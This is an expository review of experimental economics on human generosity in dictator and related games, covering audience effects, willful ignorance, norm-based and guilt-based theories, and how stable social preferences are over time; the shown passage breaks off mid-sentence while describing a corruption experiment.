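Dictators who knew the recipient was watching spent more time looking at that person's payoffs and chose less selfishly. Seeing what the recipient stood to lose may by itself have made them more generous. In Wang and Camerer's own model, looking up the recipient's payoffs raises the recipient's hopes, and the dictator then feels guilty about disappointing them. Under either explanation, dictators can't easily use ignorance as an excuse when the recipient can see whether they looked.

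### Pictures of eyes

*Nobody's watching?* (Haley and Fessler, 2005) appeared to show that even a drawing of eyes can make people more generous. Some people played a dictator game with stylized eyes on their computer screens. Almost twice as many of them gave money as in the control group, though the eyes did not make them less anonymous. Some players wore earmuffs to block the sounds of other people, and generosity seemed to fall, but not significantly.

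If the result held up, it would cast doubt on every anonymous dictator game, because people might give when they react automatically to feeling watched. It would also offer charities a very cheap way to raise money. Nettle and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 118 people and found only part of the original effect, as the eyes made people more likely to give something but did not increase the average gift. A pooled analysis of the seven dictator-game studies published by then showed the same pattern.

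Two larger meta-analyses found no significant effect of images of watching eyes on generosity. Stefanie Northover, who carried them out with three colleagues, describes them in *Can images of watching eyes increase generosity?*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One covered the amount given, in 26 experiments with 2,732 people, and the other covered the share of people who gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512 people. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity*, reports effect sizes of 0.03 for the amount and 0.13 for the share.

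Northover was also concerned that the successful studies had conflicting results about when the eyes worked. One found an effect only in men, and another only when people saw the eyes briefly. One found that the eyes worked when few people were around, and another when many were. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find an effect in some of them by chance, so conditions like these need their own replications.

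Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replied that the evidence against the effect left out field settings like those of his own studies. He accepted that the effect had proved more fragile in economic games, where researchers first reported it, but argued that it could still be real elsewhere. Testing this would require replications in similar field settings, and repeating the laboratory games would not help much.

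A more recent meta-analysis, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Ruibing Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the idea some support. It combined 216 results from 91 articles on many kinds of behavior and found a small positive effect, about enough to raise the share of people who behave well in a yes-or-no choice from 50 to 56 percent. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) found a larger effect on bad behavior, which fell by 35 percent across 15 experiments with 2,035 people. People may well react to eyes differently when they are tempted to break a rule than when they are deciding whether to share.

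The evidence now suggests that drawings of eyes have a small effect on generosity or none, far from the near doubling in the first experiment. Other striking audience effects from a single small study could shrink in the same way. But we can infer little from this about real observers, because anyone who thinks for a moment knows that a drawing can't report what they did.

### How much do real observers matter?

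Across all 134 studies of 788,164 people, Bradley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.14 between observation and helpful behavior. With two groups of equal size, that is roughly equivalent to 57 percent of observed people making the generous choice, compared with 43 percent of unobserved people. Statistical checks gave no sign that missing unfavorable studies had inflated the average.

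The effect varies widely around the average. Given the spread that Bradley and colleagues report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.46, so some audiences may make people less generous.

Bradley and colleagues looked for features of the studies that could explain this variation. These made a significant difference when they tested each one separately:

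| Comparison | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Onlookers who only watch, or no actual observer | 0.35 (onlookers) | 0.10 (no observer) |
| Repeated or single decisions | 0.27 (repeated) | 0.11 (single) |
| Games in which groups share a common resource, or bargaining games such as the dictator game | 0.25 (group games) | 0.12 (bargaining games) |
| Decisions that can or can't affect how others respond later | 0.25 (can) | 0.12 (can't) |
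| Studies inside or outside the laboratory | 0.17 (inside) | 0.08 (outside) |

Most of these differences fit the idea that people behave well to build a useful reputation. A reputation is more useful when the same people interact again, when a group is watching and when others can respond. The result for onlookers doesn't fit, because Bradley and colleagues had expected fellow players, who can return a favor, to matter more than onlookers. Only 12 studies used onlookers, and in some the observation was intense, with observers in one study standing directly behind the participants. Participants may also have wondered what would happen if they met the onlooker again outside the laboratory.

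The features in the table often occur together. When Bradley and colleagues tested them all at once, only repeated decisions still made a significant difference, so it is hard to say which of the other features matter on their own.

The correlation was 0.17 both in studies that revealed people's names or faces along with their behavior and in studies that revealed only behavior, perhaps with an ID number. It was 0.10 in studies that used mere cues, and the differences among the three groups were not significant. However, the studies also differed in many other ways, and people can still build a reputation under an ID number if they play several rounds together.

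The most relevant figures for a dictator who plays once are the 0.11 for single decisions and the 0.12 for bargaining games. Either effect is large enough to make an agent's predictions less accurate, but too small to suggest that an audience explains most giving.

### Publishing choices in 20 countries

About 80 percent of the studies in that meta-analysis came from Western, industrialized countries. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, ran a much broader test with 7,978 people, about 400 in each country. The countries included Argentina, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The researchers wanted to know whether societies rely on different emotions to make people treat strangers well. People feel guilt when they break their own standards, even in private, while shame depends on what others think.

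Participants chose between an option that was better for themselves and a fairer one that cost them a little. In one setting, they chose privately and knew how each option would affect the other person. In another, they could avoid finding out, as in Dana, Weber and Kuang's hidden-information game. In the public setting, they knew all the consequences and that the researchers would publish their choice online for all participants to see.

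Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) committed to their predictions in advance in a protocol, *Guilt- and Shame-Driven Prosociality Across Societies*. They expected information to have a stronger effect on people and societies prone to guilt, and publicity to have a stronger effect on those prone to shame.

According to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), 60 percent of participants chose the fairer option when they knew the consequences, compared with 41 percent when they could avoid knowing. The share was lower in every country when participants could avoid knowing. As predicted, the information had a stronger effect on people prone to guilt, but its effect was no stronger in countries where guilt matters more.

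Publicity made almost no difference to generosity. Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that it slightly increased generosity in some countries and slightly decreased it in others. The average effect fell within a range that the researchers had defined beforehand as negligible. People prone to shame did not respond to publicity more than others did. With nearly 8,000 participants, the study was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

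The results are stronger evidence against this kind of publicity as an explanation than for guilt, because inattention could again explain part of the effect of hidden information. The link with guilt-proneness supports the guilt explanation but isn't conclusive. People who are always selfish don't respond to information, so any trait that goes with generosity could make people look more responsive.

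In a briefing on the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (2025), Molho wrote that people who can track someone's reputation and act on it later might have a much stronger effect. She also told Dolan that people may care more about colleagues, neighbors and others they deal with regularly.

This reply is reasonable, because the public setting was a weak form of being watched. Choices appeared under pseudonyms, so other participants could learn what someone had done but couldn't identify or respond to that person. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators, by contrast, had to face everyone in the room. The reply also fits Bradley and colleagues' finding that observation has its largest effects when people interact repeatedly or can respond to each other. But Molho and colleagues did not test such audiences, so their data can't show how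 much stronger the effect would be.

Even a large effect of that kind would not necessarily count against a fixed β. A completely selfish person might give a colleague $5 today if she expected a favor worth $10 next week. Her preferences would be the same in public and in private; only the payoffs would differ. To separate concern for one's image from expected rewards or punishments, an experimenter would have to show the choice to people who know the dictator but can't reward or punish her for it. That is hard to arrange among colleagues or neighbors, who will see each other again after the experiment.

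## Which theories explain why fairness changes with the situation?

The costly exit is the strongest evidence against outcome-based preferences, because no plausible preference over money alone can explain paying a dollar to leave. The other results count against a fixed preference over payoffs only with a further assumption:

| Result | What else must be true to rule out a fixed preference over payoffs |
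|---|---|
| Dictators pay $1 to leave | Only that people prefer $10 to $9 when the recipient gets nothing |
| Dictators decline free information | They noticed the button, and pressing it cost them nothing |
| Fewer dictators give when they can also take | Their preferences have a single peak |
| Dictators leave more in taking games than in giving games | They don't treat the starting amounts as a sign of who owns the money |
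| More dictators give $1 when chance could have imposed it | They weren't doing what they thought the researchers expected |
| Dictators are more selfish when two of them share a recipient | No assumption is enough, because the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the increase |

Capraro and colleagues also treat List's taking result as a clear contradiction of outcome-based preferences. It contradicts only those with a single peak, although the increase in Botswana in the number of dictators who did nothing is harder to reconcile with outcome-based preferences.

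Several theories try to explain these results together. Each assumes that something about a person stays the same across situations, but that this is something other than a preference over who gets how much.

### Following norms

People may want to act as others think they should, and what others think may differ from game to game. In 2013, Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, expressed this idea as a formula. If each dollar counts equally, the utility of an action a is

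U(a) = money from a + γ · N(a)

N(a) is how appropriate the group considers the action, on a scale from −1 to +1. A person's γ (gamma) is the number of dollars she would give up to raise that rating by one point. Because the ratings depend on the situation, someone whose γ never changes can share in one game and keep everything in another.

Take List's game, in which a dictator with $10 faces a recipient with $5. Suppose her γ is 2 and the ratings are as follows (the numbers are invented):

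| Action | Money | Rating if she can only give | Utility | Rating if she can also take $1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share $2.50 | $7.50 | +0.8 | 9.1 | +0.8 | 9.1 |
| Keep $10 | $10 | −0.8 | 8.4 | +0.3 | 10.6 |
| Take $1 | $11 | – | – | −0.9 | 9.2 |

She shares in the first game and keeps her $10 in the second. She never takes the dollar, but the chance to take it makes keeping the $10 look respectable. An outcome-based preference can't produce this pattern, because adding an option she rejects reverses her ranking of the other two.

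Invented ratings can produce any pattern, so Krupka and Weber measured real ones. They recruited 199 people who never played the games. Each read a description of a dictator game and rated every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenters picked one action at random and paid each rater an extra $5 or $10 if her rating matched the most common one in her session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinions. The scale had no neutral point because raters might have chosen it just to make matching easier.

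Krupka and Weber first compared two games with identical final payoffs. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and can give any of it away. In the "bully" game, both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Some of the average ratings were:

| Final payoffs (dictator and recipient) | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
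| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

With these ratings, the formula predicts that people will split the money equally in the standard game, rather than keep everything, when 5 + 0.87γ is greater than 10 − 0.80γ, which means γ must be above 2.99. In the bully game, the threshold is 2.73. People whose γ lies between the two thresholds are predicted to keep everything in the standard game but split the money equally in the bully game.

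The formula never predicts a gift of $1 to $4 in the standard game, a flaw it shares with the linear Fehr–Schmidt formula. Krupka and Weber address this with a statistical model in which people usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest utility. The model also predicts fewer in-between divisions in the bully game than in the standard game, because the appropriateness of those divisions drops the most when they involve taking.

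A separate group of students then played one game or the other for money. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reports that they were more generous in the bully game. Flage's pooled estimate for taking games is in the same direction.

Krupka and Weber's raters also judged games from earlier studies. They considered leaving a dictator game far less inappropriate than keeping everything in a game with no exit, and they were more tolerant of a dictator who kept everything when she could have taken more. Other raters have judged a selfish choice less harshly when the person didn't know its consequences. A single formula based on norms can therefore explain costly exits, taking options and willful ignorance. Krupka and Weber estimated that people in several of these experiments would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.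 If the $5 corresponds to the whole scale from −1 to +1, the typical γ is about 2.5, slightly too low to produce an equal split in the standard game.

The fit is impressive, but the ratings of the earlier games are weaker evidence than those of the bully game. The same people rated four or five of the earlier games in a row, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. Krupka and Weber also knew how dictators had behaved in those games, so they were explaining results instead of predicting them. And the $5 figure describes groups of different people, so it could be the same in every experiment even if each person's γ changed from week to week.

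Only one of 24 dictators paid to leave Dana and colleagues' private game. Norms can explain this only if people find keeping everything much more acceptable when the recipient will never hear of the game. A norm-based explanation would also require people to find giving $1 more acceptable when chance might have imposed the same amount. Both are possible, and experimenters could test them by asking raters.

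Capraro and Perc doubt that social norms are the main motive. They cite an experiment by Schram and Charness in which third parties advised dictators on what they ought to do. The advice increased giving only when the dictators' choices were public. Capraro and Perc conclude that people in anonymous games mostly follow personal norms, which are their own standards of right and wrong. Their formula replaces N(a) with the person's own moral rating of the action.

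Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, found something closer to the opposite. In this experiment, 1,020 Americans played the hidden-information game, most of them after learning how often earlier players had stayed ignorant. Those told 70 percent were 12 percentage points more likely to stay ignorant than those told 10 percent, although recipients would never know who had looked. They also rated ignorance as more socially appropriate than those told 30 percent did. Participants' own moral judgments of ignorance did not differ between the groups, so behavior changed along with the social norm while personal norms did not. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

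### Protecting one's opinion of oneself

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, showed how ignorance can serve as an excuse to oneself, even though a dictator who avoids learning how her choice affects the recipient knows that she avoided it. In their self-signaling model, people can't observe their own motives directly. They judge how much they care about others from their own actions, as an outsider would, and they want to conclude that they care.

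The model adds up the value a person places on helping, the money it costs her, and her resulting self-image. Suppose that in the hidden-information game a dictator values helping the recipient at 40 cents, and that the fair choice costs her $1. The self-image values below are invented, and the selfish choice has no material gain or loss because it is the starting point:

| What she does | Cost of helping | Value of helping | Self-image | Total |
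|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, finds a conflict and is fair | −$1.00 | $0.40 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| Looks, finds a conflict and is selfish | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Looks and finds that interests align | $0 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Doesn't look and takes the $6 | $0 | $0 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

If she looks and finds a conflict, she will be fair, because 10 cents is better than nothing. But looking is worth only 30 cents on average, and not looking is worth 40, so she stays ignorant and would pay up to 10 cents to do so.

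The explanation depends on the 40 cents of self-image she keeps by not looking. Only people who care nothing for others knowingly choose the selfish option, so that choice would leave her in no doubt that she is one of them. Many people who don't look care a little, so not looking damages her self-image less. She can also truthfully tell herself that she would have been fair if she had known.

Grossman and van der Weele tested the model by changing when dictators could learn the recipient's payoffs. In one version, which copied the original game, they could reveal the payoffs before choosing. In the other, they first wrote down a choice for each of the two payoff tables and could then reveal which table applied. Someone who cares about outcomes can use the information only in the first version, but 54 percent stayed ignorant in that version, compared with 26 percent in the second (one-sided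 p = 0.013). After dictators had committed to their choices, ignorance no longer protected them, and most looked out of curiosity.

This result is hard to explain with a fixed preference over payoffs. Inattention explains it slightly more easily, because filling in a choice for each table probably made dictators think harder about what the button would reveal.

A second experiment, in Frankfurt, charged some dictators €0.50 to remain ignorant, and 12 percent of them paid, or about four people out of 33. A few of them could have made a mistake, but inattention is unlikely to explain paying a fee. When ignorance was free, 11 dictators chose it. Three of them said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid having to be nice.

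The same reasoning can explain why dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient. A completely selfish dictator would take it, so one who only keeps her own money no longer looks completely selfish, even to herself.

Self-image explains less when behavior depends on what someone else knows. A dictator who keeps everything in Dana and colleagues' private game still knows that she was selfish, so self-image predicts that she would want to leave that game as much as the ordinary one. It also cannot explain why dictators gave $1 when a gift of that size could be blamed on chance, which Andreoni and Bernheim's social-image model explains better. Grossman and van der Weele also acknowledge that earlier tests had found no evidence of self-signaling in giving.

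### Guilt about disappointing someone

A traveler in a foreign country may tip a taxi driver only because she thinks the driver expects it. Capraro and colleagues use this example to explain guilt aversion, which the economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg developed as part of a wider theory of games in which people care about beliefs as well as payoffs. A simple version for the dictator game is

U = money kept − G · max(e − g, 0)

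As in Dana and colleagues' formula, g is the gift and e is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects. G is her sensitivity to guilt. She gives exactly e if G is above 1 and nothing if G is below 1. Unlike their formula, this one doesn't penalize her for giving more than the recipient expects. Her gifts can rise and fall with e while G stays the same.

Guilt aversion explains the costly exits in the same way as that formula, including why almost nobody paid to leave the private game.

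Abraham and Krčál's Czech experiment allows a rough test of the formula when dictators can take money, because the dictators reported what they thought recipients expected. When recipients entered the game at random, the option to take lowered these reported expectations and actual transfers by similar amounts, as the formula predicts for people with a high G. But when recipients had chosen to enter, actual transfers fell more than twice as much as the reported expectations. Even the result under random entry is ambiguous, since a dictator who plans to take money may persuade herself that the recipient expects it.

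Willful ignorance is a bigger problem, because a dictator who hates to disappoint people should press the button to find out how not to. Grossman and van der Weele note that guilt could still produce ignorance if it grows faster than the probability of doing harm. Suppose that certain harm feels as bad as losing $1.50, but a 50 percent chance of harm feels only as bad as losing 40 cents. If the dictator looks, she has a 50 percent chance of finding a conflict and giving up $1 to avoid the guilt, so she loses 50 cents on average. She therefore prefers not to look, since the guilt of possibly doing harm feels only as bad as losing 40 cents.

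Guilt aversion also fails to explain Andreoni and Bernheim's result. Dictators gave less as chance intervened more often, but recipients had no reason to expect less on average, because chance was as likely to favor the recipient as the dictator.

### Caring about how a choice is described

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, gave 567 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a choice between 50 cents for themselves and 50 cents for a stranger. Only the wording differed between groups. When asked whether to "steal" from the other person, 29.5 percent let the stranger have the money, compared with 5 percent when asked whether to "boost" the other person. All participants had correctly answered questions about who would get what.

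Most of the evidence comes from the word "steal", whose results differed significantly from those for each of the other five words. Most differences among those five were too small to distinguish from chance. Still, no preference over payoffs can explain any difference between the words, because the payoffs were the same.

Capraro and colleagues argue that explaining such results requires language-based preferences, which depend on the words that describe an outcome. They define a language as a set of sentences, and a person assigns a utility to each complete and consistent description in that language. In one of their examples, Bob wants to propose to Alice only if it will surprise her. The two sentences "Bob proposes" and "Alice expects it" allow four descriptions. Bob assigns a utility of 1 to proposing when she doesn't expect it and to not proposing when she does, and 0 to the other two.

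Guilt aversion is a special case of this theory because the sentences can be about beliefs, and so is norm-following if the sentences express moral judgments. The theory also allows descriptions to be less exact than the facts. Capraro and colleagues point out that shoppers treat $59.98 and $59.99 as the same price but $60 as a different one. A dictator might likewise sort her options into "sharing", "leaving things alone" and "taking". She might then refuse to take even $1, but once she decides to take something, she has little reason to stop at $1. That would fit List's finding that the median dictator took $4.50 when the limit was $5.

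The theory doesn't specify which description a person will use. Nobody told List's dictators to think of their options in those three categories. When an experimenter changes a single word, as Capraro and Vanzo did, the theory makes a clear prediction once we know how people feel about the words. But when the experimenter adds an exit or hides a payoff, a theorist must guess how dictators describe the new situation to themselves.

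### A narrower theory of moral wiggle room

Dana, Weber and Kuang mixed several of these motives in their original account of moral wiggle room. They mentioned excuses, norms and the wish not to appear selfish to oneself or others, and left open whether other motives were involved. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) tried to turn this account into a theory that experiments could refute in *What's moral wiggle room?*.

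Fahrenwaldt and colleagues define moral wiggle room as any feature of a situation that makes it harder for others to infer a selfish intention from a selfish outcome. It can increase selfishness because people expect less damage to their social image, think that norms condemn the selfish choice less, or expect to feel less guilt. They consider social image the most important of these reasons. They expect the largest effect among people who care a lot about their image but only moderately about others, because very generous and very selfish people would act the same way regardless.

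The definition excludes some of the evidence. When two dictators share a recipient, the bad outcome occurs only if both choose it, so the recipient can infer exactly what each intended. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues therefore attribute the extra selfishness in that game to shared responsibility. They also exclude options to take from the recipient and gifts of more than half, where they think other motives may matter.

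By their own rule, the theory is false if moral wiggle room makes people more selfish but none of the three mechanisms is at work. This is a real test but a lenient one, because an experiment could show that social image plays no part without refuting the theory, as long as norms or guilt played a part.

Social image also fits the hidden-information game less well than the other mechanisms do. The recipient never learns whether the dictator looked, so a dictator who cares only about the recipient's opinion could look, take the $6 and be no worse off. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues accept that this is an open problem. One possibility they raise is that people imagine an audience and feel observed even when alone. This would make social image and self-image very hard to tell apart.

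Three of the four researchers later ran the ten-day study of willful ignorance. Its SVO scores fit the prediction about people who care moderately about others, but its results on fear of negative evaluation are surprising if social image is the main motive.

### Can these theories be wrong?

A skeptic could object that these theories are harder to disprove than outcome-based preferences. If someone shares in one game and not in another, a theorist can always say that the norm, the recipient's expectations or the description of the game changed. Capraro and colleagues observe that general models of framing can explain every result in their review "by choosing suitable frames and utility functions". Grossman and van der Weele's model has a similar weakness. It allows a second equilibrium in which staying ignorant looks worse than being knowingly selfish and, if information is easy to get,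 nobody who cares about their image stays ignorant. The model can therefore fit both widespread ignorance and almost none.

The best reply is that researchers can measure norms and beliefs separately from the choices they are supposed to explain. The people who rated the norms for Krupka and Weber never played the games. Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 people who were not players how right or wrong each action sounded, and their answers predicted which words made the players more generous. If the raters had seen no moral difference between "steal" and "boost", the explanation would have failed.

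Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected such ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that all three groups described the same norm. This agreement makes the ratings more useful, and it suggests that dictators who keep the money know what others think of that choice.

Researchers can also measure how much a person cares about norms. Capraro and colleagues describe a task by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov in which a figure walks across a screen and meets five red traffic lights. Waiting for green costs the participant money, and there is no penalty for walking through red. People who waited longer also gave more in dictator games and contributed more to group projects, although waiting did not significantly predict their offers in ultimatum games. Since waiting doesn't affect anyone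 else's payoff, its link with giving is good evidence that some generosity comes from a general willingness to follow rules.

These measurements are a stronger reply to the skeptic for social norms than for guilt aversion or personal norms, because a panel of strangers can rate social norms. The other two depend on what a particular person believes, so a researcher has to ask her, and asking may change what she does. In Hua's experiment, players who received no information about others first had to guess how many people had looked, and 32 percent of them stayed ignorant. In an earlier study with nearly identical instructions and the same online pool, but no guessing, 62 percent stayed ignorant.

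## How consistent is the same person across time and settings?

Each of these theories assumes that something about a person lasts, such as a willingness to follow norms. Most of the experiments, however, compared different groups of dictators and observed each person only once. They show how a setting affects a group's behavior, but provide little evidence of how it affects each member's.

### What an average hides

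Suppose that 100 dictators all give something, $2 on average, and that an excuse lowers the average to $1.50. Everyone might give 50 cents less, or ten people who used to give $5 might now give nothing while the other 90 don't change. An observer who knew only the averages might predict that each person would give 50 cents less than usual. That would be right for everybody in the first case, but in the second it would be off by 50 cents for 90 people and by $4.50 for the other ten.

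In the ten-day study by tho Pesch and colleagues, which followed individuals, 17 percent of participants switched from generous to selfish, and most didn't change at all. A steady average can hide individual changes that cancel out.

### The same students, months later

*Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences* (Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok, 2012) reports an experiment in which 72 students returned to the laboratory after two and a half months, and 68 of them returned again after five. The students played a public goods game, in which four people each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so for each token contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. The students also filled in a table of how much they would contribute for every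 possible average contribution by the others. The table measured each student's willingness to cooperate separately from their guess about what the others would do.

Volk and colleagues sorted the students into conditional cooperators (who give more when others give more), free riders (who never give) and everyone else. The share of students in each category hardly changed across the three sessions. Conditional cooperators made up 58, 60 and 56 percent, and free riders 25, 19 and 19 percent. Yet only half of the students stayed in the same category throughout, compared with about 22 percent expected if they had changed categories at random. Surprisingly, nine of the 18 free riders in the first session had become conditional cooperators by the second.

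The researchers then tested how well different kinds of information predicted a student's category in the last session:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Assume that everyone is a conditional cooperator | 56% |
| Her category five months earlier | 59% |
| Her category two and a half months earlier | 69% |
| Her answers to a short personality test | 66% |
| Her most recent category and her personality combined | 71% |

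Knowing what the students had done five months earlier added only two correct predictions out of 68. The ten-question personality test predicted nearly as well as the students' most recent category, mainly because agreeable people were more likely to be conditional cooperators.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. Volk and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 60 people played five similar games in a single session. From one game to the next, 67 percent stayed in the same category, almost exactly the same share as over two and a half months in the newer study. People's underlying preferences probably don't change within an hour, so many of the switches may reflect careless choices or a crude classification.

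A larger set of choices should reduce the noise. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss students make the same 117 choices twice, three months apart. Each choice was between two divisions of money with an anonymous partner, and in some the partner had first done something kind or unkind. The researchers did not decide in advance which types of people to look for. They let a statistical model find groups with similar choices, and it found three:

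| Type | Approximate share | When ahead of the partner | When behind the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | Pays 86 cents to give the partner $1 | Pays 19 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | 50% | Pays 15 cents to give the partner $1 | Pays 7 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Averse to being behind | 10% | Roughly selfish | Pays 78 cents to take $1 from the partner |

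The types were stable over the three months, and so was which students belonged to each. The types also helped predict what the students did in other games, where students could return trust, reward kindness or punish unkindness. The three types required only 12 estimated parameters, but they predicted individual behavior almost as well as separate estimates for each person, which required 640. This is the best evidence that someone who has watched a person make many choices can predict her choices in a new game.

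The evidence has limits. The three-type model predicted that students averse to being behind would never return a partner's trust, but they did when it cost them fairly little. Models with two or four types were also much less stable than the three-type model, which sorted students most clearly. The most important limit is that the students were anonymous and knew the payoffs in both sessions, so the study tested stability over time and across payoffs, but not across circumstances such as being identifiable or not knowing the payoffs.

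The estimates also poorly predict behavior in at least one earlier experiment. A willingness to pay 86 cents when ahead corresponds to a β of about 0.46, and 15 cents to about 0.13. In the visible-payoff version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, choosing the fair option requires a β above 0.2, so only the strong altruists, about 40 percent of people, should choose it. In fact 74 percent did, although that version had only 19 dictators, who came from a different population.

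Preferences can also last through conflict. *On the Stability of Social Preferences in Inter-Group Conflict* followed a sample of Austrians around the heated 2016 presidential election and found that their preferences toward members of their own group and the opposing group stayed largely stable over about three months.

### Six years in a Vietnamese village

The longest test took place outside the laboratory. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2012), in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, recorded what about 200 households in the Mekong delta contributed on four occasions:

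| Year | What the household could contribute | Anonymous? | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Its own money, for a wooden bridge | No | 46% |
| 2009 | Part of a 400,000-dong gift, for a concrete bridge | Yes | 2% |
| 2010 | Days of labor on the road to the bridge | No | 76% |
| 2011 | Part of a 200,000-dong gift, in a public goods game | Yes | 5% |

Households that gave more on one occasion tended to give more on the others. The six correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. After adjustment for income, use of the bridge and other differences, five remained positive and at least marginally significant, while the sixth, between the 2010 labor and the 2011 game, fell to about zero.

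Even at the highest of these correlations, one contribution accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other. Carlsson and colleagues reply that perfectly stable preferences can produce low correlations. In their example, half the population is selfish and never gives to charity, while the other half is altruistic and gives 20 percent of the time. Nobody's preferences change, but the correlation between gifts to two charities is only 0.11.

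The example is a good defense of stable preferences, but it also shows how hard they can make it to predict behavior. A person who gives once must be an altruist, but the chance that she gives next time is only 20 percent, compared with about 9 percent for a person who refuses once. An observer would need to see about ten refusals in a row to be 90 percent sure that someone is selfish.

The highest correlation, 0.37, was between 2005 and 2010, the two appeals in which neighbors could learn what each household gave. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how sensitive they are to social pressure, and that this sensitivity may be stable too. If so, someone could be consistently generous in public without being generous in private. The data can't confirm or rule this out, because these were also the two appeals that asked households for their own money or time instead of part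 of a gift.

### How much does wiggle room count against social preferences?

Fehr and Charness conclude from their review that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. Students, the usual subjects, seem unrepresentative. In the studies compared in the review, which all used the same test, 29 to 58 percent of students were selfish, but only 5 to 20 percent of people in general population samples were. Researchers have also seen other-regarding behavior at stakes of up to $10,000.

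The review uses a German survey panel to illustrate stability over time. In 2016, 65 percent of the panel was averse to inequality and 5 percent was selfish; in 2018 the figures were 68 and 8 percent. But these group shares don't show whether individuals stayed in the same category. Among the students Volk and colleagues studied, the shares were equally steady even though half the students changed category.

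A stronger part of the defense is that people can apply the same idea of fairness everywhere and still share different amounts. Fehr and Charness describe a 2007 experiment, led by Cappelen, in which pairs of people invested money, earned different returns by luck, and then divided the total. Suppose that one person has produced 400 and the other 200. This could happen because both invested 100 and the first was luckier, or because their luck was the same and the first invested twice as much:

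| Idea of fairness | Same investment, different luck | Different investment, same luck |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 300 and 300 | 300 and 300 |
| Divide in proportion to investment | 300 and 300 | 400 and 200 |
| Let each keep what he or she produced | 400 and 200 | 400 and 200 |

Someone who follows the investment rule looks generous in the first case and strict in the second, though her idea of fairness hasn't changed. Cappelen's team estimated that 44 percent of participants favored equal splits, 38 percent the investment rule and 18 percent the production rule. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, the corresponding shares were 23, 43 and 35 percent. So a person who refuses to share may think sharing would be unfair.

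Fehr and Charness's discussion of moral wiggle room relies mainly on Exley and Kessler's six studies of about 6,400 people. When people had none of their own money at stake, information avoidance fell by only 14 to 34 percent, depending on the study, so Fehr and Charness conclude that self-image explains at most a minority of willful ignorance.

That is a good reply to the claim that most fairness is a pretense, but it does less to support predictions based on past fairness. If a dictator takes the $6 without checking the recipient's payoff and their interests conflict, the recipient gets $1 whether the dictator wanted an excuse or overlooked the button.

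### From one game to another, and out of the laboratory

In 2011, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran the cross-game test that Fehr and Schmidt had suggested, using dictator, ultimatum, prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. According to Carlsson and colleagues, inequity aversion explained the group's behavior reasonably well but individuals' behavior considerably less well. Volk and colleagues report that only about a third of the subjects consistently followed a plausible rule across the games.

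A model can predict how many people in a group will be fair without predicting which ones. Suppose it correctly predicts that 40 out of 100 people will share in each of two games. If sharing in one game were unrelated to sharing in the other, only about 16 people would share in both, even though 40 would still share in each game.

Blanco and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Bruhin and colleagues' success in predicting behavior in new games, probably partly because a few decisions give a much noisier picture of a person than 117 decisions do. The standards of success also differ. Bruhin and colleagues mainly showed that their types predicted behavior better than demographics and personality did, and predictions can meet that standard while still often being wrong.

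Links between the laboratory and everyday behavior are weaker still. Carlsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Benz and Meier in which gifts to charitable funds correlated positively but relatively weakly with the same people's donations outside the experiment. Laury and Taylor found generally weak links between laboratory altruism and giving to a charity, some in the opposite direction from what was expected. In a Peruvian study by Karlan, people who returned more money to someone who had trusted them were also more likely to repay their loans, but those who had trusted others with more money were not. Games seem to predict real decisions best when the two are closely similar, as with returning a stranger's money and repaying a loan.

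### When people don't use an excuse

Past behavior would be a better guide in any setting that made people ignore excuses. Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva (2021) seem at first to have found such a setting in *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*. In their experiment, 480 Russian students played in groups of four. Two "firms" solved arithmetic problems and could bribe an "official" for a contract, and a "citizen" earned more if the better-performing firm won. In half the groups, the official saw the bribes but had to press a button to see how well the firms had performed.

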